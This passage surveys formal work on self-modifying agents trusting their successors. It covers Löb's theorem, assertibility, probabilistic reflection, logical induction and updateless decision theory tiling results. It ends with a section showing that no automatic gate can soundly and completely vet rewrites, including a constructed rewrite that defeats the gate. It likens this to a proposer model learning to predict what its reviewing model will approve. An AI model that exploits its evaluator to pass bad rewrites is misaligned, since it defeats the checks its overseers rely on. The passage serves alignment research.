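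The notebook problem is about whether an agent can trust its own past proofs. An agent that has run out of memory proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. A week later it needs the theorem and finds the note. It can infer that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true, so it has to prove it again.

The third test is whether an agent can leave itself running. Most proof-based agents with a strict safety requirement will prefer to destroy themselves, because they can't prove they will be safe in future. A waterfall agent avoids this by replacing itself with a slightly modified version, but it must do this every time it examines its own code. Parametric polymorphism passes the test, but Yudkowsky objected that it does so only technically. In his view, such an agent trusts its later self only because that self is later, and in effect still wants to be changed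 in the one way that the passage of time changes it.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's repair lets an agent act on the entry in the notebook without first concluding that the entry is true. He calls a statement *assertible* if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics, this means an argument that establishes the statement, rather than a list of symbols that some formal system accepts.

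His axioms allow an agent to infer "A is assertible" from A, which he calls capture. They also preserve assertibility under ordinary reasoning. For instance, if A and "if A, then B" are both assertible, so is B, and if A(n) is assertible for each number n, then so is "A(n) for every n". He leaves out release, which would allow the agent to infer A from "A is assertible". He also leaves out the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility, so the agent can't assume that every statement either is or isn't assertible.

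A sentence L that means "L is not assertible" shows why. If L were true, capture would make it assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false, and by capture "L is false" is assertible. Without release, the reasoning stops there, with no contradiction. With release, the agent could also infer that L is not assertible, since any assertible sentence would be true and L is false. But that is what L means, so L would be both true and false.

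Weaver adds these axioms to a system S, along with one stating that all the other axioms are assertible. The enlarged system can then prove that everything it proves is assertible. This follows by induction on the lines of a proof, since the axioms are assertible and each step preserves assertibility. Löb's theorem does not block this result, because the system concludes only that A is assertible, not that A is true.

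To make this useful, Weaver adds a rule for action, the box rule, under which "A is assertible" permits any action that A permits. A machine can then act when its assistant reports a proof of A, without checking every line. The rule also closes the gap between proving that each instance of a claim is provable and proving the general claim, and it covers the case in which the machine has proved only that A is either true or provable.

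He proves that if S is sound, the enlarged system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. It would not be enough for S to be consistent. If S is Peano Arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano Arithmetic contains a contradiction, the enlarged system is consistent but proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Since every statement follows from 0 = 1, the system also proves that every statement is assertible, so a machine that follows the box rule may do anything for which it has a permission condition.

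Delegating to a successor is harder than using an assistant's proofs, because the machine has to approve all the successor's future judgements at once. Weaver's simplest solution is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. For a self-modifying agent, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

His other answer adds an infinite list of symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with axioms that make each one 1 larger than the next. The first agent acts if it can prove that the goal will be assertible to degree κ₁, meaning that "it is assertible that" is applied κ₁ times. The second agent must prove the same for κ₂. When the first agent reasons about the second one's proof, it adds one degree of assertibility. Since κ₂ + 1 = κ₁, the first agent can install the second. All the agents use the same system and differ only in what they must prove.

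No whole numbers could satisfy all of these axioms, since a decreasing sequence of whole numbers has to stop. The axioms are still consistent, because any finite set of them can be satisfied together. Weaver finds a "nonstandard flavor" in both of the 2013 constructions and in his own, and doubts that there is a standard solution. He also assumes, without proof, that his soundness theorem carries over to the system with the extra symbols.

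His derivation also seems open to the procrastination paradox. It requires the second agent to take some action, but installing a third agent counts as an action, so each agent could just install the next. The workshop summary raises a separate problem for the idea of ignoring layers of assertibility when acting. Ignoring them solves the notebook problem, but an agent that watches a copy can prove only that the copy had a proof with some unknown number of layers.

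### A probabilistic truth predicate

Weaver had to give up the inference from "assertible" to "true" because of a theorem Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s. A consistent system that contains arithmetic can't define a predicate "true" for its own statements such that "A is true" always agrees with A. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in this theorem.

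They replace truth with probability. Let P(A) be the probability that a system assigns to a statement A, and let the system's language include a symbol for P, so that it can also assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Their reflection condition covers every statement A and all fractions *a* and *b*:

If *a* < P(A) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(A) < *b*") = 1.

The system is therefore certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. Consider a sentence L that means "the probability of L is less than 0.5". If P(L) were 0.4, the system would be certain that P(L) is below 0.5, and so certain of L, which would make P(L) equal 1. If P(L) were 0.6, it would be certain that L is false, which would make P(L) equal 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.5. The system avoids a contradiction at 0.5 because it is certain that P(L) lies between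 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer limits, but gives only even odds that P(L) is below 0.5.

They used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an assignment of probabilities exists. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky presents this as a possible triumph over Tarski's theorem but adds that the proof does not provide a way to compute the probabilities. An agent therefore could not use the assignment as it stands.

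The condition also holds only when stated from outside the system. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes this outer principle from an inner one, which states in the system's own language that the condition holds. A system that satisfies the outer principle can be certain that its probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the usual laws. But the post proves that the system must give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent *and* satisfies the inner principle. If it is certain that it is coherent, it is also certain that it violates the inner principle. This is a serious drawback for an agent that wants to check whether a successor reasons as it does.

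According to the workshop summary, the probabilistic system is also subject to a version of the procrastination paradox. In the flushing example, every controller can assign probability 1 to a later flush, and these assignments are consistent with one another even though no controller ever flushes. The summary's author did not know whether the system overcame the Löbian obstacle.

### Reflection in a working theorem prover

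Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar turned part of this theory into software in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They implemented a principle of the form "if A is provable, then A" in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. This logic allows general statements about properties and functions as well as about individual objects.

One repair uses a model of higher-order logic built inside higher-order logic itself. Any provable statement is true in that model. For a given statement A, software produces a proof, which HOL4 checks, that A means the same inside the model as outside it. So if A is provable, A holds.

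To build the model, Fallenstein and Kumar had to assume the existence of a large cardinal, a set so big that the usual axioms can't prove it exists. The principle gets past Löb's theorem because higher-order logic *with* this assumption proves the soundness of higher-order logic *without* it, just as S₁ proves the soundness of S₀. One assumption therefore supports one level of trust. They also showed how to implement parametric polymorphism by assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. If the assumptions are wrong, the proofs may be worthless, and checking them in HOL4 would not reveal it.

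The grant-maker Open Philanthropy published reviews of the paper in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). An internal reviewer declined to count polymorphism as a contribution of the paper because the idea was older. In a reply that Open Philanthropy also published, MIRI said it had chosen the paper mainly for Kumar's work on the theorem prover, and that polymorphism had already passed peer review in 2014. The software is a tool for producing proofs, not an agent that rewrites itself, and it does not change the logical limits of polymorphism.

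### Logics without introspection

Ahrenbach removes transitivity, one of the facts that Löb's theorem depends on. Transitivity is the step from "A is provable" to "it is provable that A is provable". In a logic of knowledge it becomes positive introspection, under which an agent that knows A knows that it knows A. His two "Löb-safe" logics drop this axiom for both knowledge and belief. They also drop negative introspection, under which an agent that doesn't know A knows that it doesn't, because negative introspection and the other usual axioms together imply positive introspection.

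The logics keep the axioms that whatever an agent knows is true, that it believes what it knows, and that it never believes a contradiction. Each adds a condition to keep belief from being too weakly constrained. In the first logic, an agent that believes A must not believe that it doesn't know A. The second requires only that it doesn't *know* that it doesn't know A. Ahrenbach considers such modesty realistic for agents with incomplete information. He rejects the stronger rule that an agent that believes A must also believe that it knows A, because this would bring back positive introspection for belief.

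Ahrenbach does not discuss successors, but his axioms seem to permit an agent to approve one. Suppose the tank controller's successor opens the valve to a setting only if it knows the setting is safe. Whatever an agent knows is true, and the controller knows the axioms, so it knows that the successor's settings will be safe. The controller could not approve a successor that acted on belief alone in this way, because beliefs can be false.

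However, the axiom that makes this possible causes trouble of its own. His agents can form sentences about themselves, so let L mean "the agent does not know L":

1. If the agent knew L, L would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know L.
2. That is exactly what L means, so the logic proves L.
3. The agent knows whatever the logic proves, so it knows L, which contradicts step 1.

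This argument goes back to the logician Richard Montague's work in the 1960s and does not use introspection. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem no longer follows from his axioms, but that is not enough to make self-reference safe for knowledge. Weaver rejected release for a similar reason.

A proof-based controller could not adopt this repair anyway, because transitivity for proofs in arithmetic is a fact about proof-checking that choosing different axioms would not change.

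In more recent work, Amin proposes requiring a proof with every change, and sees progress in verification and large language models as a reason to try again where earlier methods failed. A change that replaces the proof checker itself would still require a reason to trust the new one. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility rather than proof-based agents.

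| Repair | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Marcello's waterfall | Endless successors, none below a chosen strength | Unsound systems; no exact copies; procrastinates |
| Fallenstein's series | The same, with sound systems | Works only for goals whose failure a program could detect; no exact copies |
| Parametric polymorphism | Endless exact copies with one sound system | Goals must mention κ; can't imitate a copy's present decision |
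| Weaver's assertibility | Agents can act on proofs that they haven't checked | Successors that act need an endless descending list of symbols, and seem able to procrastinate |
| Probabilistic truth predicate | Near-exact certainty about the system's own probabilities | Gives no way to compute them; rejects the inner reflection principle; procrastinates |
| Reflection in HOL4 | Machine-checked proofs that a provable statement is true | Assumes one large cardinal, or infinitely many for polymorphism |
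| Löb-safe logics | Löb's theorem does not follow | No introspection; self-reference still makes knowledge contradictory |

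## Does reasoning with probabilities remove the obstacle?

The tank controller is stuck because it acts only on proof. An engineer choosing a new controller would accept good evidence that a flood is very unlikely. An agent that maximises expected utility can judge a successor the same way, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it from trusting one as strong as itself. But it still needs a reason to expect that the successor will choose well, and so far researchers have had to assume much of that reason.

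### Where Löb's proof breaks down

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed utility indifference, worked through the proof of Löb's theorem with probabilities in place of provability. Write P(A) for the probability that a system gives to the statement A. With 0.9 as an example of a threshold, the counterpart of Löb's theorem would be:

If the system proves "if P(A) is at least 0.9, then A", then it proves A.

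The original proof used a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then A". The probabilistic version makes L equivalent to "if P(L) is at least 0.9, then A". The original proof also used transitivity, the step from "L is provable" to "it is provable that L is provable". This step is less precise for probabilities because, as with the probabilistic truth predicate, the system has access to its own probabilities only to within a small margin. It is guaranteed to be certain that P(L) is at least 0.9 only if P(L) is slightly higher, say 0.91. The proof therefore shows only that "if P(L) is at least 0.91, then A". L requires A to hold whenever P(L) is at least 0.9, so the proof cannot establish L and cannot continue.

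A theorem can be true even if one proof of it fails, so Armstrong also gave a counterexample, in which A is 0 = 1:

1. The system proves that 0 = 1 is false, and can therefore prove that it gives this denial a probability of at least 0.99.
2. If it knows that the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to 1, it can prove that P(0 = 1) is at most 0.01.
3. It can then prove "if P(0 = 1) is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false.
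4. The counterpart of Löb's theorem would now have the system prove 0 = 1, which it has just refuted.

A proof-based system can't take the second step because it can't prove its own consistency. Probabilities are different because raising the probability of a statement lowers the probability of its negation by the same amount.

Demski and colleagues start from this observation and note that Armstrong did not prove that any agent trusts its successor. Suppose the tank controller and its successor both open the valve to a setting only if they judge it at least 99.9 per cent likely to be safe. Before installing the successor, the controller has to believe that settings the successor rates this highly are safe about 999 times in 1,000. Löb's theorem no longer rules out this belief, but the controller does not yet have a reason to hold it.

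### Agents that can look up their own behaviour

An agent also needs a way to have beliefs about itself. Gödel's coding made this possible in formal logic, but probability theory had no equivalent until Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein developed reflective oracles at MIRI.

An oracle, in this sense, is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", even if M can consult the same oracle. A program could try to contradict the oracle by asking whether it outputs 1 more than half the time and then doing the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no at random, with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong. The oracle may answer at random only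 in such borderline cases.

With a reflective oracle, an agent can calculate the expected utility of an action in a world that contains the agent itself and others like it. It can check a successor by asking the oracle what the successor would do in every situation. But this breaks the Vingean principle, which requires the agent to trust its successor without such predictions. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for project partners, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski points out that it is easy to trust someone if you can foresee everything they will do, and adds that our universe doesn't appear to allow this kind of computation.

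### Beliefs that no simple trader can exploit

A more realistic approach starts from the fact that thinking takes time. Before anyone calculates a distant digit of π, it is reasonable to give a 10 per cent probability to its being 7, even though arithmetic already determines the digit.

The usual defence of the laws of probability doesn't cover uncertainty about mathematical facts, such as a digit of π. According to this defence, anyone who breaks the laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. For example, someone who gives a 60 per cent chance to rain and a 60 per cent chance to no rain will pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and get $1 back. But a certain loss shows a fault in the bettor's reasoning only if the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor. A bookmaker who has already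 calculated the digit of π can take money from anyone who hasn't, however sensible they are.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed in 2016, sets a weaker requirement. The system assigns each statement a price between 0 and 1, as if it ran a market in them, and revises the prices every day. Fast programs act as traders, and the system must set its prices so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

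This leads to a form of self-trust. Suppose the system prices a statement at 0.5 today, although a simple program could predict a price of 0.7 next month. A trader could buy now and sell later. If such opportunities kept coming, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the system must eventually stop offering them. Its expectation today therefore approaches the average of what it thinks it will expect later. Similarly, in the long run, if all the system learns about a statement is that its later self will assign a probability of at least 0.7, it will assign at least about 0.7 now. The proof-based controller could not treat a later judgement as a reason for belief in this way. However, there is no guaranteed date by which the system will reach this self-trust, and early prices can be almost anything.

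Sam Eisenstat used this property to prove a limited tiling result. On every turn, his agent takes whichever of two actions has the higher expected utility. It could instead let a rival program, B, choose for the next *k* turns. Eisenstat proved that, in the long run, the agent expects no gain from doing so.

The argument removes B's turns one at a time, starting with the last. Suppose B would choose the next two actions. If the agent chose the second one instead, it would compare both options at that point and take the better, so it would do at least as well as B. The agent can take account of this now because its present expectations match its expected later ones. Letting B choose one action is therefore at least as good as letting B choose two, and by the same comparison, letting B choose none is at least as good as letting B choose one.

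Several of the assumptions stand in the way of a more general result:

- **The agent can work out B's actions in advance.** B cannot respond to the environment or to the agent's own beliefs. The result therefore doesn't cover a successor that the agent can't predict, which is the case that matters.
- **Utility is a known formula applied to the sequence of actions.** The agent can go back and calculate what it would have gained from actions it didn't take. A real agent that has rewritten itself never observes what would have happened without the rewrite.
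- **The agent expects as much from "whatever I choose" as from its best specific action.** This must hold even if B has chosen some of the recent actions. An environment can break the condition by simulating the agent and paying 0 for the action that the simulation picks and 1 for the other. The agent learns to expect 0 from whatever it chooses, but 0.5 from each of the two actions. If the environment goes on simulating the old code after a rewrite, the agent has good reason to rewrite itself.
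- **The number of turns, *k*, is fixed.** Each extra turn adds a condition that holds only in the long run, so if *k* keeps growing, the conditions may never all hold at once.

In the last problem, the small risk of failure in each rewrite adds up. An agent could reach a distant goal by continuing, but it may never start because it isn't sure it will keep going at every stage.

### A decision theory that rewrites itself

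Eisenstat's setting also leaves out environments that react to predictions of what the agent will do. This is a serious gap because such environments can make an agent abandon its way of making decisions even if there is nothing wrong with its beliefs or goal.

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers an agent two boxes. The clear box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, agents that take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and agents that take both receive $11,000.

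Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it would cause. By the time the agent chooses, it can't affect what is in the closed box, and taking the clear one adds $1,000 either way, so the theory implies taking both. Now suppose the agent learns on Monday that the predictor will examine its code on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Wednesday. On Monday, the agent can still cause the predictor to fill the closed box by rewriting its code. By the same causal standard, a successor that takes only the closed box has an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for the present program. The agent therefore replaces its decision theory. It has no reason to make the successor take one box when the predictor has already examined the old code, because a rewrite can't affect a past prediction.

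Evidential decision theory judges an action by how good it would be to learn that the agent had taken it. It recommends taking only the closed box, since doing so is good evidence that the box is full. But it does poorly on counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads.

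Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. An agent that follows either theory and knows about the toss in advance would prefer a successor that pays.

A self-modifying agent has to choose between the answers to "which action is best now?" and "which policy is it best to have?", because it can install the better policy before the toss. Some philosophers would say the answers don't conflict because the questions are different, and an agent that can't change itself could accept both.

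Shulman's example of an agent that makes itself value retaliation has the same structure. The agent changes its goal only because, the way it currently makes decisions, it would not retaliate once the damage was done. If it already chose whatever response would have been best to commit to, and its rival could predict this, it could deter the rival without changing its goal.

### Two versions of updateless decision theory

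Wei Dai proposed a theory of this kind, updateless decision theory (UDT), in 2009. An agent following UDT chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

Let *o* be an observation, which includes anything in the agent's memory, and let *a* be one of the actions available after it. A policy π gives a response to every possible observation, and π* is the agent's own policy. E is the expected value of the utility *u* according to the agent's prior, *p*. "Argmax" means the option that gives the highest value. The first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time:

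π*(*o*) = argmaxₐ Eₚ(*u* | π*(*o*) = *a*)

The agent sees *o* but doesn't update its prior on it. It calculates how well things would go overall if it responded to *o* with *a*. In counterfactual mugging, the agent therefore still values paying on heads at $45 after seeing the coin land heads.

In 2010, Dai found that this version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second time, and asks again. The agent knows the rules throughout. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. Each choice then depends on what the agent's prior says about the other:

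| Chance that the other choice is red | Expected value of green | Expected value of red |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9.00 | $0.50 |
| 50% | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| 90% | $1.00 | $4.50 |

If the agent thinks the chance of red is above two in three, it presses red on both occasions and gets $5. Its belief about itself turns out to be correct, so experience won't correct it.

Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

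π* = argmax_π Eₚ(*u* | π* = π)

It compares all four combinations of presses and picks green both times.

A UDT 1.0 agent stuck on red has a reason to rewrite itself. Pressing green now and also fixing its second response as green would be worth $10, more than either button alone. So UDT 1.0 can't tile in every situation, and a theorem about it has to exclude cases like this one.

### Theorems that assume coordination

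Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem for updateless decision theory (UDT) before their March 2025 paper. They say one decision trusts another if the agent making the first decision would not prefer to modify the second when it had the chance.

In this model, a self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to one or more observations. Each self-modifying action has an imitation that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot may alter its own circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to. An agent's *effective policy*, written eff(π), replaces every self-modification with its imitation and directly includes the responses the self-modification would have forced. It produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. The model excludes loops of self-modifications that never settle and assumes that every self-modification works.

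The first assumption is policy fairness. If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then

Eₚ(*u* | π* = π₁) = Eₚ(*u* | π* = π₂)

A fair environment rewards agents for what they do, not for how they are built. It could fairly punish agents for walking east, since they could walk elsewhere, but not for being written in C++. Any tiling theorem needs an assumption like this, because otherwise the environment could reward agents just for rewriting themselves.

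Policy fairness is sufficient to ensure that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself. Under this assumption, any policy that includes self-modification is worth exactly as much as its effective policy, which contains none. In the button game, fixing the second response as green is worth $10, but so is just pressing green twice. The theorem doesn't exclude a self-modification that is exactly as good as leaving the agent unchanged.

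Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles its whole policy in a single calculation never has to trust a separate decision. No powerful agent could work like that either, since it would have to decide in advance how to respond to everything it might observe. UDT 1.0 is closer to the Vingean principle, because it makes each choice without knowing exactly what the others will be.

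Their theorem for UDT 1.0 adds an assumption called policy coordination. If some policy π is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of its responses must also look at least as good on its own. For every observation *o*,

Eₚ(*u* | π*(*o*) = π(*o*)) ≥ Eₚ(*u* | π*(*o*) = the agent's actual response to *o*)

The agent that is stuck on red violates this condition. It would get $10 by pressing green twice, instead of the $5 it gets, but because it sees a 90 per cent chance that it presses red on the other occasion, pressing green on this one looks worse than pressing red. An agent that expects itself to press green meets the condition in the same game.

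The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that after some observation *o*, UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one. That action is then part of its policy.
2. By policy fairness, the effective policy is worth as much as the actual one.
3. By policy coordination, the effective policy's response to *o* must look at least as good as the self-modifying action.
4. But that response is an ordinary action, which contradicts the first step.

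The conclusion here is very close to the assumption. Demski and colleagues assume that the agent considers its own decisions good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable", and the agent's trust in itself follows from that. The proof does not depend on how the agent makes its decisions.

### An agent that reasons about its own decision rule

The paper's third theorem tries to derive trust from the agent's knowledge of its own decision rule. It considers an agent at observation *o* that can take a self-modifying action *m*, which fixes its response to another observation, *r*, as *b*. The theorem has five assumptions:

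- **Limited self-modification:** *m* changes only that one response, and *b* is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness:** *m* is worth exactly as much as its imitation, m̂, would be if the agent were going to respond to *r* with *b* anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax:** suppose the agent calculates the best pair of responses to *o* and *r*. If it leaves its response to *r* to that calculation, without knowing the result, it expects at least as much as it would from the best specific pair.
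- **Action coordination:** the agent is certain that the response to *r* that looks best on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure:** the agent is certain that its responses are whatever UDT 1.0 selects, though it may not know what they are.

The proof shows that some ordinary action is always at least as good as *m*. E(*o*: *a*) is the expected utility if the agent responds to *o* with *a*, and E(*o*: *a*, *r*: *b*) is the expected utility if it also responds to *r* with *b*.

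1. By fine-grained fairness, E(*o*: *m*) = E(*o*: m̂, *r*: *b*).
2. The imitation is only one of the ordinary actions, so this is at most the value of the best ordinary action at *o* combined with *b* at *r*.
3. Since *b* is only one possible response to *r*, that value is at most the value of the best pair.
4. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least as much if it takes the best ordinary action at *o* and leaves *r* to the joint calculation.
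5. By action coordination, the joint calculation selects the same response to *r* as UDT 1.0 would on its own.
6. The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 at *r* in any case, so the value in step 4 is simply the highest E(*o*: *a*) of any ordinary action *a*.

This is a better result than the previous two, because the agent's trust now rests partly on knowing how it decides. It also meets the literal requirement of the Vingean principle, since the agent doesn't have to know what it will choose at *r*. An earlier version of the theorem, in the paper's appendix, needed a stronger form of coordination. The agent had to expect that knowing one of its choices would never change which option was best for another. The button game always violates that condition, because an agent that knows it will press red on one occasion should press red on the other too.

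The restriction to one response leaves out most of the rewrites that matter. Gandhi's pill would change his responses to countless situations, so the third theorem doesn't cover it, although the first two do. Installing a faster successor would also change many responses. Demski and colleagues expect that others can loosen this restriction a good deal, but not remove it for agents that learn from experience. An agent can't learn whether a permanent change was a good idea, because it will never see all the consequences.

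They are also unhappy with faith in joint argmax. Suppose the tank controller could fix Tuesday's valve setting on Monday. It expects a setting of 30 per cent to be worth 7 and one of 20 per cent to be worth 6. If it leaves the valve free, a long calculation that it hasn't yet done will determine Tuesday's setting. Faith in joint argmax requires it to expect at least 7 from whatever that calculation selects. But suppose it thinks the calculation has a 1 in 10 chance of going wrong, with a result worth −20, and will otherwise find a setting worth 8. It then expects 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2 from the calculation, which is less than 7, so it fixes the valve at 30 per cent.

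The assumption rules out such doubts, which any agent with limited computing power may have about itself. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The assumptions also place one expectation inside another, so the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. The 2013 truth predicate could handle these, but no computer could calculate it.

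### An agent that has not finished thinking

Logical induction seems the natural way to handle an agent's uncertainty about its own calculations, but UDT relies on the agent's prior, and a logical inductor's early prices are close to arbitrary. An agent that did what it would have committed to at the start would therefore be acting on prices set before the inductor had done much computation.

Demski and colleagues hope that a suitable version of UDT would ignore its early beliefs except where they matter to someone else's predictions. Their example is a variation on counterfactual mugging in which the coin may have any bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If ten practice tosses all land heads, the chance of another head is 11 in 12.

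A UDT agent uses information unless it has a good reason not to. If the predictor bases its payment on what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads, the UDT agent uses the evidence too. It refuses to pay, because paying is worthwhile only if the chance of heads is below 10 in 11, and the ten heads put the chance above that. If the predictor instead bases its payment on how likely the agent was to pay, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen, the UDT agent pays despite the ten heads, as though the coin were fair.

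Getting the same behaviour from an agent that learns by thinking is harder. Such an agent changes its mind without seeing anything new, so it isn't clear what should count as an observation. If the observation is the agent's complete list of probabilities, the agent has no reliable probability for the sentence that states it, because that sentence is far longer than any sentence on the list.

In unpublished work that the paper describes, Eisenstat fills in probabilities for these very long sentences. If φ is any statement and *Q* is a possible list of tomorrow's prices, he requires that

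today's P(φ) = the sum, over every possible *Q*, of P(tomorrow's list is *Q*) × the price of φ in *Q*

Each day's change of mind then counts as an ordinary update on new information. This isn't enough to make the long sentences sensible. An agent could satisfy the equation by being certain that its prices will never change, in which case it would have considered every real change impossible.

In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto tried to define a version of UDT for agents that reason in this way. According to the 2025 paper, the version was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would lead to one. Two of these are that the expected values of two quantities should add up to the expected value of their sum, and that an agent that believes a general claim should believe its instances. They warn that even this result would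 be "woefully unrealistic".

### Demski's case for probability, and his later work

In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski writes that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks probabilistic tiling results can be strong enough and that their solutions look much less suspicious. He also thinks an agent is better described as maximising expected value than as proving every action safe, and he would rather prove safety properties of the whole system.

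He still expects reasoning like Löb's to be useful for cooperation between agents, but hopes to replace Löb's theorem with Payor's lemma. With □A again meaning that A is provable in a system S, the lemma is:

If S proves "if □(□A → A), then A", then S proves A.

For example, A might be "everyone in the group cooperates". The lemma has a short proof:

1. A → (□A → A), which is true whatever A is.
2. □A → □(□A → A), from step 1 by necessitation and distribution.
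3. □A → A, from step 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□A → A), from step 3 by necessitation.
5. A, from step 4 and the assumption.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this proof doesn't require a self-referential sentence or transitivity. Transitivity is the step that loses precision when probabilities replace proofs.

Demski's second paper on trust, *Communication & Trust* (2025), came out of a conference where Garrabrant suggested letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate. *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (abramdemski, 2025) records that the first informal proof was wrong and that Demski restarted the formal version several times. In *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), he calls the finished paper an incremental improvement. The first paper treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work. In the second, the agent assigns every action some chance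 of disrupting its computation. This is more realistic, since a robot that walks down a wet staircase may damage its circuits without intending to modify itself.

In the January 2026 update, most of his hope for further progress comes from Eisenstat's work on how concepts form. That work might make it possible to define corrigibility, for example, in a way that survives a change in how the agent describes the world. The tiling theorems do not deal with the kind of ontological crisis de Blanc studied, because their agent keeps the same prior and utility function throughout.

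Demski had already warned in *Seeking Collaborators* that researchers could completely solve the problem for agents with limited computing power and still learn little about when people should trust an AI. Such a solution would mainly concern AI systems that trust each other and have fully specified values. MATS's *Abram Demski*, which describes the research he supervises for that mentoring programme, refers to "fundamental unknowns" in how to argue that an AI is safe, particularly in how one agent can trust another.

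## Can an automatic check decide which rewrites to accept?

An agent could use a gate, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed rewrite, instead of relying on its own judgement of a successor. The gate might be a proof checker, a set of tests or a second AI model that reviews the first one's code. No gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. But when the goal is to keep an invariant, rejecting an improvement does much less harm than accepting a bad rewrite.

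### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about a program's behaviour, meaning what it outputs for each input, however its code is written. If some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure that always finishes can determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

The reason goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. For any program M, a programmer can write a new program that runs M and then outputs 1 if M stops. The new program has the property "outputs 1 when given 0" exactly when M stops, so a procedure that could determine for every program whether it has this property would also solve Turing's problem.

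In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover properties of the program's text. For example, counting the states in a program's description is enough to check whether it has at most 100. A gate can therefore always check whether a rewrite leaves a given file untouched, but it cannot always check whether the rewrite leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The theorem also allows a procedure that is right about many programs and gives no verdict on the rest.

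### A rewrite that defeats the gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to self-modification. In its model, every program has a true score, which measures what the program's builders care about and may be impossible to compute. The gate receives the current program and a proposed replacement, and must always answer yes or no. It is sound if it accepts only replacements with a higher true score, and complete if it accepts all of them.

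Their main example uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given 0, and it scores 0 if it outputs anything else or never stops. Let the present program, *p*, output 0, so that its score is 0. For any gate, there is a replacement, *q*, that works as follows when given 0:

1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace *p* with *q*.
2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

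A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way. Since the gate always finishes, *q* does too. If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof adds a specific rewrite on which the gate fails, and it works for any score that depends only on behaviour and ranks at least one behaviour above another. They compare *q* to a proposer that exploits its evaluator, such as an AI model that writes research code and learns to predict what a second model will approve. The comparison is loose, because a real proposer would gain little by writing a program that is good only if the gate rejects it, though it might well look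 for bad rewrites that the gate accepts.

Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the wrong answer at most one time in three. A computer could work through every possible sequence of tosses, calculate how often the gate accepts a rewrite, and accept the rewrite if that is at least half the time. This would be a perfect gate without any randomness, which the proof rules out. Hiding the gate's code may stop a proposer from writing *q*, but *q* still exists, so the gate is still not both sound and complete. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, so whether people would do better remains open.

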